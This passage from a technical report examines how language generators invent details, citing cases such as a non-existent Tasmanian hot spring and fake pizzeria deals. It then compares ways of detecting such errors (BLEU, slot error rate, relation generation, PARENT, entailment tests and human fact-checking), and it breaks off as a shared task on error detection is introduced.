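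Experience with voice assistants does not seem to solve the problem. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) followed older people who used the devices at home for a month. Of the 414 errors in one analysis, 176 occurred when participants asked for information, and participants resolved only 36 of those. Their success rate did not clearly improve over the four weeks. These errors included many kinds of failed interaction, so the figures do not measure how often false answers went undetected.

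An invented detail about a restaurant may be harder to catch than the errors in these experiments. Many adults know something about the Titanic, and a careful reader can spot the contradiction in the advice about the wolf. But hardly anyone knows what an unfamiliar coffee shop charges, and "Cotto is a coffee shop with a low price range" contains no contradiction to find on rereading. The difference between speech and text may therefore matter less here, because a reader without the data can check the claim little better than a listener can.

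### What happens when people act on an invented detail

Reiter objects to invented content in medical, financial and engineering texts, and also in many consumer texts, such as restaurant recommendations. Invented content does less harm in consumer applications, but people still spend time and money based on what they read. In a reply to a blog reader, Reiter also distinguishes between average and worst-case performance. A rare but serious error may barely change a system's average score and still make the system unsuitable.

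The exchange began with an example from machine translation. A reader living in Denmark had seen Google's translation tool change prices in Danish kroner into Swedish or Norwegian kroner, or dollars. The translated price would look normal to a visitor who could not read the original.

News reports describe similar errors in published descriptions, some of which reached customers. In January 2026, CNN reported that an AI-generated blog post on the Tasmania Tours website had recommended the "Weldborough Hot Springs", a "tranquil haven" in the forests of northeast Tasmania (Ralphs, 2026). Weldborough is a real place, but it has no hot springs. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that the post led tourists to visit this remote place in search of them.

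Kristy Probert, who owns the local hotel, was puzzled when visitors began asking about the springs in September, months before the story made the news. The operator told reporters that the company outsourced some of its writing because it lacked the staff to keep its website fresh (The New Daily, 2026). The operator said some of the AI content was "perfect" and some was completely wrong.

A rental advertisement is closer to data-to-text generation, because it describes one property with a limited set of features. In 2024, the Australian estate agency LJ Hooker used ChatGPT to write a listing for a house in Farley, New South Wales. The listing named nearby schools that did not exist, according to OECD's *LJ Hooker Apologizes for AI-Generated Real Estate Listing Error* (2024), and the agency corrected it only after Guardian Australia got in touch. According to RICS, a professional body for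 surveyors, the listing called the "proximity to excellent educational institutions" one of the property's standout features, which could have led a family to choose the house.

The nearest real counterpart to Cotto's low prices comes from Stefanina's, a pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, advertised deals that the restaurant did not offer, according to WSB-TV's *Restaurant is fighting fake deals generated by Google AI*. PMQ's *Family owned pizzeria beleaguered with angry customers when Google AI goes rogue* reports at least two such deals and says that some customers became angry when the manager, Eva Gannon, would not honour them. According to Landymore's *Whine and Dine*, the restaurant asked customers to stop using Google's AI to look up its specials.

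In these cases, the hotel owner and the restaurant staff noticed the errors because they knew the facts independently, while the customers had only the text. The cases do not show how often data-to-text systems make such errors, since a blog post or a search summary is not generated from a fixed record.

Errors can be easier to see in pictures than in text. Restaurant Online's *Just Eat apologises for surreal AI generated food images* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the delivery company Just Eat paused the rollout of a tool that generated menu images, after some of them turned out confusing and surreal. A customer can tell that a surreal picture of a meal is wrong without knowing the menu, but a sentence about a discount or a hot spring looks the same whether it is true or false.

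### Would showing the data or marking doubtful content help?

The simplest remedy is to show readers the record next to the text. The E2E rankings suggest that this would help, since Sheff2 fell from first place to the bottom when raters could see the input, although they also answered a different question. It is less reliable for catching additions. The worker who gave the invented price 85 points could see the record, and the crowd workers who looked specifically for added information marked it in many template texts that probably had none.

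The form of the record also affects whether people notice an invented detail. Comparing Cotto's three facts with a sentence takes a few seconds, and a customer who cares about the price could see that none is listed. Checking a longer, linked source takes more effort. The workers in the study by Łajewska and colleagues could open the linked pages, but they were about equally confident whether they had a supporting source, an unsuitable one or none. Over a loudspeaker, a system can present the record only by reading it out, and a plain template would do the same job.

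Another option is to highlight passages that may be wrong, which Anderl and colleagues mention showed promise in earlier work on chatbot answers. They are less sure that general disclaimers would help, because their participants believed the assistants' answers even though they trusted such assistants less than encyclopedias.

*Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) tested a related idea in speech. Participants dictated sentences and listened to the computer's transcription, presented in four ways. The results suggest that changing the audio according to the recogniser's confidence can help people catch mistakes. However, those participants knew what they had said, so a change in the audio could prompt them to compare the transcription with their memory. A person asking about Cotto has nothing to compare the answer with, and could only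 treat the marked phrase with caution or ask again.

A data-to-text system would also need a reliable way to decide what to mark. The decoder's probabilities are a poor guide, because a common phrase can be probable even when the input doesn't support it. A separate check against the input would be better, but a system that can identify an unsupported price can usually delete it. Marking makes more sense for inferences worth keeping. If the system writes "It serves French food, so it may have a good choice of wine", the customer can tell which part comes from the data and which part is a guess.

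When a business prepares text in advance, someone with access to the facts can check it before customers see it. An estate agent can compare a listing with the property file, and a tour operator can check a map to see whether a hot spring exists. A voice assistant composes its answer on the spot, which leaves no time for such a review, so any check has to be part of the system.

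## Can matching words and values measure invented details?

An automatic check has to compare a text with either the data or a human-written text about the same data. The simplest methods compare strings by counting shared words, searching for known phrases, or extracting names and numbers and looking them up in a table. Developers rely on these methods because they may need to score thousands of outputs after every change to a model, and human judges would cost too much.

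### BLEU and the wording of a reference text

BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many of an output's word sequences also occur in a reference text. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. For each length from one to four, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that the reference contains, p₁ to p₄, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

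An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. B penalizes short outputs. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

Reiter suggested a test case. Suppose the reference text is "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers." Reiter expected the false sentence "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." to get a better BLEU score than the true text "Cotto is a coffee shop. It is located near The Bakers." If each full stop counts as a token, the calculation goes as follows:

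| | False: "a pub" | True: two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 7/8 | 9/13 |
| Pairs | 5/7 | 7/12 |
| Triples | 3/6 | 5/11 |
| Sequences of four | 1/5 | 3/10 |
| Length penalty B | 0.88 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The false text has the higher share of matches for single tokens, pairs and triples. Its share is lower only for sequences of four, because "pub" is in the middle of a short sentence and keeps nearly all of them from matching. So Reiter's guess was wrong for standard BLEU, though it would have been right for a version that stopped at triples (0.60 against 0.57). But a gap of only 0.04 between a true text and a false one makes BLEU a poor test of accuracy.

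The type of error doesn't affect the score either. "Cotto is a place near The Bakers" omits the venue type, while most readers would accept "Cotto is a café near The Bakers", but both also score 0.44. Each replaces "coffee shop" with one word that isn't in the reference, and BLEU ignores what that word means.

BLEU penalises the extra words in TGen's text, whatever they mean. The text scores only 0.34 with the invented detail "with a low price range", and it still scores 0.34 if the harmless phrase "that people can go to" replaces it.

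Additional reference texts help with paraphrases, because an n-gram can match any of them. But the crowd workers' texts can also contain details that aren't in the data. If one worker had given Cotto a low price range, TGen's invention would have matched that text and raised TGen's score. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where a few invented words hardly change the score.

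### BLEU scores and human ratings in the E2E challenge

Dušek and colleagues tested how well BLEU and four similar scores agreed with human ratings of each system's outputs. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.19, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no linear relation. BLEU's correlation with ratings of overall quality was at most 0.11 for any system.

Part of the weakness probably comes from the human ratings, since different workers used the open-ended scale differently. The outputs of a single system may also be too similar for any score to separate them well. However, comparisons between systems show the same problem:

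| System | Method | BLEU | Fully correct: crowd / script | Place for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug | neural, checks its candidates | 0.66 | 74% / 91% | 1 |
| Zhang | neural, tracks coverage | 0.65 | 43% / 27% | 17–19 |
| Chen | neural, tracks coverage | 0.59 | 27% / 11% | 20–21 |
| TUDA | handwritten templates | 0.57 | 74% / 100% | 2–4 |
| Sheff2 | neural, no check | 0.54 | 26% / 5% | 20–21 |
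| FORGe1 | handwritten rules | 0.42 | 68% / 92% | 10–14 |

Slug and Zhang have almost the same BLEU score, although Slug's texts were correct far more often. FORGe1 scores well below Sheff2, even though the script marked 92% of FORGe1's texts as correct and only 5% of Sheff2's. BLEU favors neural systems because they learn the usual phrasing of the reference texts, while a rule-based system uses the wording its developers chose.

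### Slot error rate

Slot error rate ignores style and counts facts:

slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong values) / slots in the input

This handles Reiter's example correctly. The true two-sentence text has an error rate of 0%, and the sentence with the pub has a rate of 33% because one of its three slots has the wrong value.

The measure does not distinguish between kinds of error, though. TGen invented a price range, Gong left out the venue type, and Sheff2 gave the wrong venue type. Each output has one error in three slots, so all three score 33%, even though some of these errors can do more harm than others.

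Evaluators also differ in what they count as an error. In the E2E evaluation, Dušek and colleagues counted repetitions as errors. Under that rule, "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers. It is a coffee shop." also scores 33%, although every word is true. An evaluator who counted "pub" as two errors would give Sheff2's sentence 67%. The rate can exceed 100%, because a text about a three-slot input could invent values for all five other attributes.

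Separate scores for precision and recall are more informative. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, label each fact as correct, extra, omitted or incorrect, and calculate

precision = correct / (correct + extra + incorrect)

recall = correct / (correct + omitted + incorrect)

They apply the formulas to triples, but they work for slots too:

| Output for Cotto | Correct slots | Error | Slot error rate | Precision | Recall |
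|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen: "a low price range" | 3 | 1 extra | 33% | 75% | 100% |
| Gong: "a place" | 2 | 1 omitted | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Sheff2: "a pub" | 2 | 1 incorrect | 33% | 67% | 67% |

An addition lowers only precision, an omission lowers only recall, and a wrong value lowers both. These scores don't reflect how much harm an error does unless someone weights the errors, for example by counting a wrong dose more than a missing adjective.

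All these formulas require a person or program to identify the facts in the text. When Wen and colleagues used slot error rate in 2015, their system wrote placeholders for all the values, so a program only had to count placeholders. Most E2E systems wrote most values out in words, so the evaluators needed their phrase-matching script.

In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) checked such a script by hand. On 200 human-written texts, it made errors on 4.2% of slots, with at least one error in 39 of the texts. For one text, the input gave a price range of "less than £20" and the worker wrote "a price range of £20", which the script did not detect as a price. On 400 outputs from four versions of TGen, the script made only two mistakes, because neural systems tend to use common phrasing.

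That second result is little evidence of how well the script detects invented details. The manual check found missing slots in the 400 outputs, but no added or wrong ones. The script therefore counts omissions well and rarely raises a false alarm on this kind of text, but this sample could not test whether it catches additions.

A more serious limit is that the script checks only eight attributes. If a generator wrote "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers, with a sunny terrace and a fine selection of wines", inventing the terrace and the wines, its slot error rate would still be 0%. A developer can add a pattern for terraces after seeing one in an output, but can't list in advance everything a generator might invent.

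Even within the eight attributes, the script has few chances to record an addition, because the average E2E test input uses nearly seven of them and leaves about one for a system to add. If an input has all eight, an invented price can only count as a wrong value or a repetition. A system can omit any attribute in the input, however, which probably explains some of the large gap between omissions and additions in the script's counts for the E2E systems.

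### Relation generation

A list of phrases would not get far with a basketball report, which can combine hundreds of statistics in many ways. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, introduced the RotoWire dataset together with a measure for such texts, which they called relation generation. RotoWire's summaries average 337 words, and each game has 628 records in its table. The measure works in three steps:

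1. A program finds the names of players, teams and cities in each sentence, along with the numbers and a few other values, and forms every possible pair of a name and a value.
2. A trained classifier decides what type of statistic each pair expresses, such as points or rebounds, or that the two are unrelated.
3. The program looks up each resulting fact in the table.

For example, one summary reports that the Atlanta Hawks defeated the Miami Heat 103–95. The pair "Miami Heat" and "95" should receive the type "points", and the fact is correct if the table has a matching record. Precision is the share of extracted facts that match.

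Nobody had to label training examples for the classifier. If a sentence mentions a player and the number 8, and the table gives that player 8 rebounds, the program assumes that the sentence is about rebounds. Sometimes several records fit, as when the player also scored 8 points. For a name e and a value m, let T(e, m) be the set of types that fit. Training then minimises

−Σ log Σ p(t | e, m)

where the outer sum runs over all pairs and the inner sum over the types t in T(e, m). The classifier can satisfy this by giving a high probability to any of the fitting types, and other examples help it learn which type the wording suggests. On unseen summaries it was more than 90% accurate, but it found only about 60% of the facts that the records supported.

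The table compares the best neural system with a simple template system. The figures for the professional summaries come from the development set, and the others from the test set.

| Source of the summaries | Precision | Matching facts per summary | BLEU (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional writers | 91.8% | 12.8 | – |
| Template system | 99.3% | 49.6 | 6.8 |
| Best neural system | 71.8% | 12.8 | 14.5 |

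BLEU and relation generation rank the two systems in opposite orders. The neural system has more than twice the template's BLEU score, but more than a quarter of the facts extracted from its summaries don't match the table. Each summary has roughly five facts that don't match and about 13 that do.

The professional writers presumably did not get 8% of the statistics wrong, so much of their shortfall must come from the classifier misreading varied prose. The template's uniform sentences are easy to parse.

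Wiseman and colleagues also asked crowd workers to count the supported and contradicted facts in sentences from 20 games. For the weakest neural system, 42% of the counted facts were supported, compared with a relation generation precision of 48%. For the system with the highest precision, the figures were 67% and 69%. The agreement is encouraging, but the workers marked 0.7 contradictions per sentence in the professional summaries, which suggests that many of their marks were mistaken. The workers had no category for claims that the table neither supports nor contradicts.

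Relation generation has the same gap. One neural summary describes a Utah win in Salt Lake City, but later says the visiting Houston Rockets secured victory "in front of their home crowd". That phrase contains no statistic for the program to look up. The fault is even clearer in the template system, whose last sentence always says that one team will next play the Dallas Mavericks at home and the other will travel to play the Bulls. Wiseman and colleagues adapted this sentence from a real report and used the same opponents every time, so nearly every summary ends with invented fixtures, yet the system achieves 99.3% precision.

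### PARENT: comparing a text with the reference and the table

Relation generation needs a classifier trained for each domain, while BLEU needs only reference texts but counts everything in them as correct. This is a problem in WikiBio, where the references often differ from the infoboxes. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) had three crowd workers judge each of 1,100 sampled references. By majority vote, 62% contained information that could not be inferred from the table.

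One infobox describes Michael Dahlquist, a drummer born in Seattle. The reference sentence gives his name and dates and says that he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the table doesn't mention the band. Dhingra and colleagues wrote three alternative endings and scored them with BLEU, with ROUGE (another word-overlap score) and with PARENT, their own measure:

| Ending | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
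|---|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the output with the invented band first, because "in the" and "band" also occur in the reference. PARENT, which compares the output with both the reference and the table, ranks it last. An n-gram in the output counts as correct if either supports it. An n-gram in the reference matters for completeness only to the extent that the table supports it, so the score does not penalise a system for leaving out Silkworm.

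The weight w(g) links the text to the table by estimating how likely the table is to support an n-gram g. In the simplest version, w(g) is the share of the words in g that occur anywhere in the table, including the attribute names. For Cotto, "near The Bakers" has a weight of 1, "pub near" has ½ and "low price range" has 0.

Let m(g) be 1 if an n-gram matches between the output and the reference, and 0 if it does not, with the same limit on repeated matches as in BLEU. For n-grams of length n, the precision is the average credit over all the n-grams in the output:

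Pₙ = Σ [m(g) + (1 − m(g)) × w(g)] / (number of n-grams in the output)

The recall against the reference is a weighted share of the reference's n-grams:

Rₙ = Σ m(g) × w(g) / Σ w(g)

A geometric mean over lengths one to four turns these into a single precision P and a single reference recall R(ref). A second recall, R(table), measures how much of the table the output covers. For each record, it takes the share of the value's words that appear in the output in the right order, and then averages over the records. The final steps are

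R = R(ref)^(1−λ) × R(table)^λ

PARENT = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The parameter λ sets how much the table counts in the recall. Researchers can tune it to human judgements, or set 1 − λ to the share of the table that the reference covers. The reference for Cotto covers all three slots, so the second method gives a λ of 0 and only R(ref) counts.

In the sentence about the pub, five of the seven pairs match the reference. Of the other two, "a pub" earns nothing and "pub near" earns ½, which makes P₂ = 5.5/7. The same calculation for the other lengths gives a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.39 and a PARENT score of 0.51. The table shows the results for this and four other texts, all with the same reference:

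| Text about Cotto | BLEU | Slot error rate | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a coffee shop located near The Bakers" | 0.66 | 0% | 0.75 |
| "a coffee shop. It is located near The Bakers" | 0.48 | 0% | 0.65 |
| the same, with "that people can go to" after "shop" | 0.34 | 0% | 0.53 |
| the same, with "with a low price range" after "shop" | 0.34 | 33% | 0.53 |
| "a pub near The Bakers" | 0.44 | 33% | 0.51 |

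PARENT separates Reiter's two texts more clearly than BLEU does, scoring the true one 0.65 and the false one 0.51, but only because the false text lacks the words "coffee shop". Precision, the part of the score meant to register false content, is higher for the false text (0.71 against 0.64), because "It is located" has no match in the reference or the table either. For the same reason, the invented price range and the harmless filler get the same score.

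### How well does PARENT agree with people?

Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 comparisons in which a crowd worker saw a data table and chose the better of two sentences. They used these choices to rank the systems in two groups. The first group had four systems of very different types, and the second had 13 settings of one neural model that differed mainly in how much they reported and how accurately. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the human scores.

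| Measure | Four different systems | 13 settings of one model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 | −0.03 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Relation generation | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| PARENT | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

A developer who used ROUGE to choose among the 13 settings would have tended to pick the worse ones. PARENT's result depends on the comparison with the table, since its average correlation fell to 0.17 without the weights w(g). Relation generation also did well, even though the extraction model Dhingra and colleagues trained for WikiBio had an F-score of only 35%. A noisy measure can still rank systems if its errors affect them all about equally.

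The correlation is limited evidence because it rests on only four points, one for each system. The workers also judged naturalness and informativeness along with faithfulness, so agreement with their choices does not show that PARENT detects inventions specifically. PARENT was also much less reliable for individual sentences. When used to pick the better of two texts, it agreed with the worker about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% expected by chance. Some of those disagreements may reflect careless workers, since only one person judged each pair.

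PARENT's advantage is smaller when people wrote the references from the data. On systems from the first WebNLG challenge, the version of PARENT that learns its weights from training data had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of meaning. The correlation was 0.78 for BLEU and 0.86 for CIDEr, a word-overlap score that gives more weight to rare phrases.

### Paraphrase, inference and words in the wrong place

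Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that their simple weights do not account for paraphrase and that complex inferences would need a better model. If a restaurant's price range is "more than £30", the word "expensive" has a weight of 0, the same as an invented word. A reference text that uses "expensive" solves the problem for that word, but not for "pricey" or "upmarket".

The opposite error also occurs, because the weights depend on which words are in the table, not on how they relate to each other. In the WebNLG output that moved the Acharya Institute to Mumbai, "Mumbai" gets full credit because it appears elsewhere in the data. Similarly, if the program splits attribute names into words, the slot familyFriendly[no] would support the phrase "family friendly".

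The version with learned weights handles some paraphrases. It estimates how often a word appears in the reference texts when a given value appears in the table, so it could learn that "expensive" goes with "more than £30". But it would also learn the crowd workers' habits. If enough of them wrote about wine when the food was French, the measure would give "wine" more weight for every French restaurant and treat a common guess as a fact in the data.

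PARENT also gives full credit to any n-gram that matches the reference, even if the table doesn't support it. Dhingra and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a system is very unlikely to invent the same extra detail as the reference, such as the band name Silkworm. That is reasonable for biographies but less so for restaurants, where there are only a few price ranges and venue types. If a crowd worker added the word "restaurant" when the input didn't support it, a neural system could easily do the same and receive full credit.

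A later variant, PARENT-T, avoids this by comparing the output with the table alone, as *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains. But the reference can then no longer support ordinary words such as "is" and "located". Another variant, described in *ToTTo* (2020), is for tables that contain far more than the text should mention. It limits the extra credit for covering the table to the highlighted cells.

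These problems still affect comparisons between current systems. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) compared T5, an older model they trained on the task, with four large language models that received only instructions and three examples. On the 2017 WebNLG test set, T5 had the best BLEU score (58.6, against 51.9 to 55.5) and the best PARENT score (0.69, against 0.65 to 0.67). But when two other language models checked each text against its triples, T5 did worst, with faithfulness errors in 12 to 18% of its outputs, depending on the judge, against 2 to 10% for the other four models.

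Across all the systems, the scores that use reference texts correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.36) with the judges' faithfulness ratings. T5 has an advantage on those scores because it learned the style of the reference texts, as the neural systems did in E2E. The judges are also an imperfect standard, because in a sample that people checked, they caught most of the wrong relations and garbled names but missed nearly all the plausible additions.

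## Can entailment models, language-model judges or trained people find what matching misses?

A script with patterns for eight attributes cannot detect an invented terrace, and BLEU gives an invented price the same score as harmless filler. To catch such additions, a checker has to compare the meaning of the text with the meaning of the data. Since 2020, researchers have tried doing this with entailment models, large language models and carefully selected people.

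### The entailment test

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives probabilities for three relations between them. The premise may entail the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis follows from it. It may contradict the hypothesis, or it may do neither, a case known as neutral. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used a ready-made model of this kind to check data-to-text outputs. They first convert each input fact into a sentence with a simple template, so the Cotto input becomes "Cotto is a coffee shop" and "Cotto is located near The Bakers". The check then runs in two directions:

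1. To find additions, the premise is all the fact sentences together and the hypothesis is the generated text. If entailment is not the most probable relation, the text contains an addition.
2. To find omissions, the premise is the generated text and the hypothesis is one fact sentence at a time. Each fact that the text does not entail counts as an omission.

A perfect entailment model would give these results for Cotto:

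| Text about Cotto | Do the facts entail the text? | Does the text entail each fact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a coffee shop with a low price range", then the correct location | no | yes | addition |
| "a coffee shop near The Bakers, with a sunny terrace" | no | yes | addition |
| "a place near The Bakers" | yes | not the coffee shop | omission |
| "a pub near The Bakers" | no | not the coffee shop | both |

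The test catches the low price range because neither fact sentence implies a price. It catches the terrace for the same reason, although nobody wrote a pattern for terraces. A wrong value fails in both directions, so it gets the same result as an omission plus an unrelated addition.

Dušek and Kasner illustrate the test with real probabilities. Their input describes Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave a probability of 0.97 that the text entails the location, but only 0.04 that it entails that Blue Spice is a pub, so the test reported an omission. The model gave a probability of 0.11 that the facts entail the text, so the test also reported an addition. The test's confidence score for the whole text is the lowest of these probabilities, here 0.04.

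The test can identify which fact was omitted because it checks the facts one by one, but it checks the generated text as a whole, so it can't identify which phrase was invented. Checking for omissions makes sense only if the text should state every fact. For a basketball report, an evaluator could check only for invented details, though Dušek and Kasner did not test the method on texts of that length.

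### How well the entailment test works

Dušek and Kasner compared the test's verdicts with three other sources. The table shows how often the test agreed with each on whether a text was fully correct. The test had two versions, one with a template for each type of fact and one with a single template for all facts, "The [attribute] of [subject] is [value]".

| Texts | Compared with | Number of texts | Specific templates | Single template |
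|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG systems | crowd ratings | 2,230 | 78% | 77% |
| E2E systems | phrase-matching script | 13,230 | 93% | 87% |
| Versions of TGen | expert annotation | 400 | 98% | 83% |
| Human-written E2E texts | expert annotation | 200 | 70% | 64% |

Despite scoring 98% for TGen, the test did worse than the script. Its precision and recall imply that it found 36 of 38 faulty texts and raised seven false alarms, which makes nine errors, whereas the script made only two on the same texts. Nearly all the faults were omissions, so the result is little evidence of how well the test detects additions.

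The test did much worse on human-written texts. The figures imply that it found 50 of the 80 faulty texts and wrongly flagged 30 others. Much of the trouble came from the word "restaurant", which was used loosely. When Dušek and Kasner ignored that value, the test found nearly 98% of the faulty texts, but its overall accuracy was still only 76.5%.

Some disagreements were the fault of the other source. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and sided with the entailment test in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases. They were judging their own method, but their examples are informative:

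- The script found no expression of family-friendliness in "Cheap Chinese food for all the family", because it had no pattern for that phrase. The entailment test accepted it.
- The script ignored "beautiful" in "Giraffe is a beautiful restaurant", because no attribute covers beauty. The entailment test marked the text as containing an addition, probably because of that word.
- The entailment test rejected "adult only" as a paraphrase of familyFriendly[no], and "cheap" for a price range of less than £20. Such problems of interpretation were the most common type in the E2E sample, with 40 cases.
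- The test accepted "a moderate restaurant" as a statement about price, which the script did not.
- On WebNLG, a template rendered the language of the book *Aenir* as "One of the languages of Aenir is English language". The test then rejected the correct output "aenir is written in english".

Rejecting "adult only" is defensible because the phrase goes beyond the data, but rejecting "cheap" is harder to defend. The problem with *Aenir* comes from the template, not the generated text, so anyone who applies the test to a new dataset still has to write and check the templates, although E2E needed only eight.

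### Asking questions of the data and the text

Another approach replaces the single verdict on entailment with a set of questions. *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) uses one model to write questions and another to answer them. The answering model looks in the text for answers to questions based on the data, which can expose omissions, and in the data for answers to questions based on the text, which can expose additions. For TGen's output, a suitable question would be "What is the price range of Cotto?" The answer in the text is "low", but the data contain no answer.

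In one WebNLG example, the data list James Craig Watson as the discoverer of the asteroid 101 Helena and peritonitis as his cause of death. One system produced a garbled sentence about a "james patson" who died in California. The question "Where did james patson die?" had no answer in the data and scored 0. An evaluator can see what went wrong by reading the failed questions, but not from a single score.

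Few datasets contain questions about tables, so Rebuffel and colleagues made their own by generating questions from the reference texts and pairing them with the corresponding data. On WebNLG, the resulting score correlated with human ratings of meaning at 0.74, compared with 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. On WikiBio the correlation was only 0.18, but this was the best result and the only statistically significant one. When they trained the models on restaurant data instead, the correlation fell only to 0.72 on WebNLG but was no longer significant on WikiBio.

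The divergent references in WikiBio may be part of the problem. If a reference mentions a band missing from the infobox, the training data contain a question about the band that can't be answered from the infobox. A model trained on such pairs may learn to guess answers.

### When BLEU rises and entailment falls

Entailment scores can change the conclusion of a study. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, published in October 2026, used BLEU and entailment to evaluate descriptions of 500 ToTTo tables. One of the models was LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The prompt contained up to ten example tables with their reference descriptions, chosen for their similarity to the table being described.

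| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (× 100) | 11.3 | 21.5 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Average probability of entailment | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

With five examples instead of none, BLEU nearly doubled, from 11.3 to 22.0, while entailment fell from 0.78 to 0.52. A developer choosing by BLEU alone would have picked a version of LLaDA trained further on ToTTo, which had the highest BLEU score in the study, 24.2, but an entailment score of only 0.36.

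Part of the fall in entailment may come from how the study prepared its data. It kept only the highlighted cells of each table, so some reference texts contained names that were missing from the input. One input contained only the year 2016, the film title *Kids in Love* and the role Evelyn, but the reference text also names the actress, Alma Jodorowsky. LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams played the part, and the version with additional training named Colin Hanks. Training on such examples would teach the model to name an actor even when the input doesn't supply one.

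The entailment test can flag both additions and wrong values, but its probabilities do not reliably distinguish between them. When LLaDA invented the actor for a 1987 film, the entailment model gave a probability above 0.999 that the table contradicted the sentence. The correct label was neutral, because the table named no actor. The model made the same error with Blue Spice, giving a probability of 0.72 for contradiction although the facts did not mention children.

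In the study's manual check of 30 outputs per model, produced with three examples in the prompt, 47% of LLaDA's outputs were judged faithful, compared with 27% for the version with additional training and none for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two older left-to-right models. The share of outputs with a substituted name rose from 23% to 40% with the additional training. The differences between the two LLaDA versions amount to five or six texts, so they could be due to chance. The results include no figures for MDLM, the other diffusion model. The manual check also used only one prompt setting, so it cannot confirm that additional examples made LLaDA less faithful.

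The study covers one dataset and models small enough to run on a laptop's graphics card. It shows that BLEU and entailment scores can move in opposite directions, but it does not show whether diffusion models in general are more or less faithful than other models.

### A protocol for human fact-checkers

To judge an automatic check, researchers need a reliable list of the errors in a set of texts. The crowd workers' marks in the E2E challenge were too noisy to serve as one. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents a much stricter procedure for finding errors in computer-generated basketball reports.

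The candidates were highly rated workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with US bachelor's degrees. Each first annotated a text whose errors were already known, and had to find at least 70% of them. Of the 18 who tried, ten made no real effort, four failed, and one passed but took no further part. The remaining three, who all regularly watched or played basketball, annotated every report.

The annotators marked each error in the text, gave a correction and chose one of six categories:

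- a wrong number
- a wrong name, including places and days of the week
- a wrong word, such as "out-scored" for the team that scored less
- a context error, where a statement is literally true but misleading
- a statement that is impossible or too time-consuming to check
- any other error

In one context error, the text names Marc Gasol as the Grizzlies' leading scorer and then says Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the opposing team. When a sentence could be corrected in several ways, the annotators chose the correction with the fewest changes. For example, if a sentence gave one player's points and rebounds to another, they marked one wrong name rather than two wrong numbers.

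Thomson and Reiter corrected annotations that broke the rules, then combined the three sets by majority vote. In 21 reports averaging 289 words, they counted 418 errors, about 20 per report. There were 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words. The rest were rarer types of error or ones the annotators could not agree how to categorize.

The annotators agreed well on the categories, with a kappa of 0.79 (kappa measures agreement, allowing for chance, and its maximum is 1). But all three gave the same answer for only 237 of the 418 errors. When one annotator disagreed with the other two, that annotator had usually marked no error. In most of the cases that Thomson and Reiter inspected, the annotator had missed the error, so a single careful annotator is not enough.

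For each report, the procedure takes each annotator 20 to 30 minutes and a researcher half an hour. It costs about $30 per report in wages and fees.

Relation generation, which looks up a text's names and numbers in the table, did poorly against this standard. An extended version found 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, but only about a quarter of all errors, because it cannot detect the other types. Some systems had scored above 90% on relation generation in earlier papers, but a measure that misses so many errors can give a high score to a very inaccurate text. Thomson and Reiter tested three systems, which averaged between 15 and 21 errors per report. They suggest that a published sports report should have less than one error, and a medical report that supports clinical decisions less than 0.001.

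### The shared task on finding errors

Thomson and Reiter then invited other researchers to find the same kinds of errors more cheaply. They had the same three people annotate 90 reports, gave 60 to the participants for training and kept 30 for the test. In *Generation Challenges*, Thomson and Reiter (2021) report the results for four teams.

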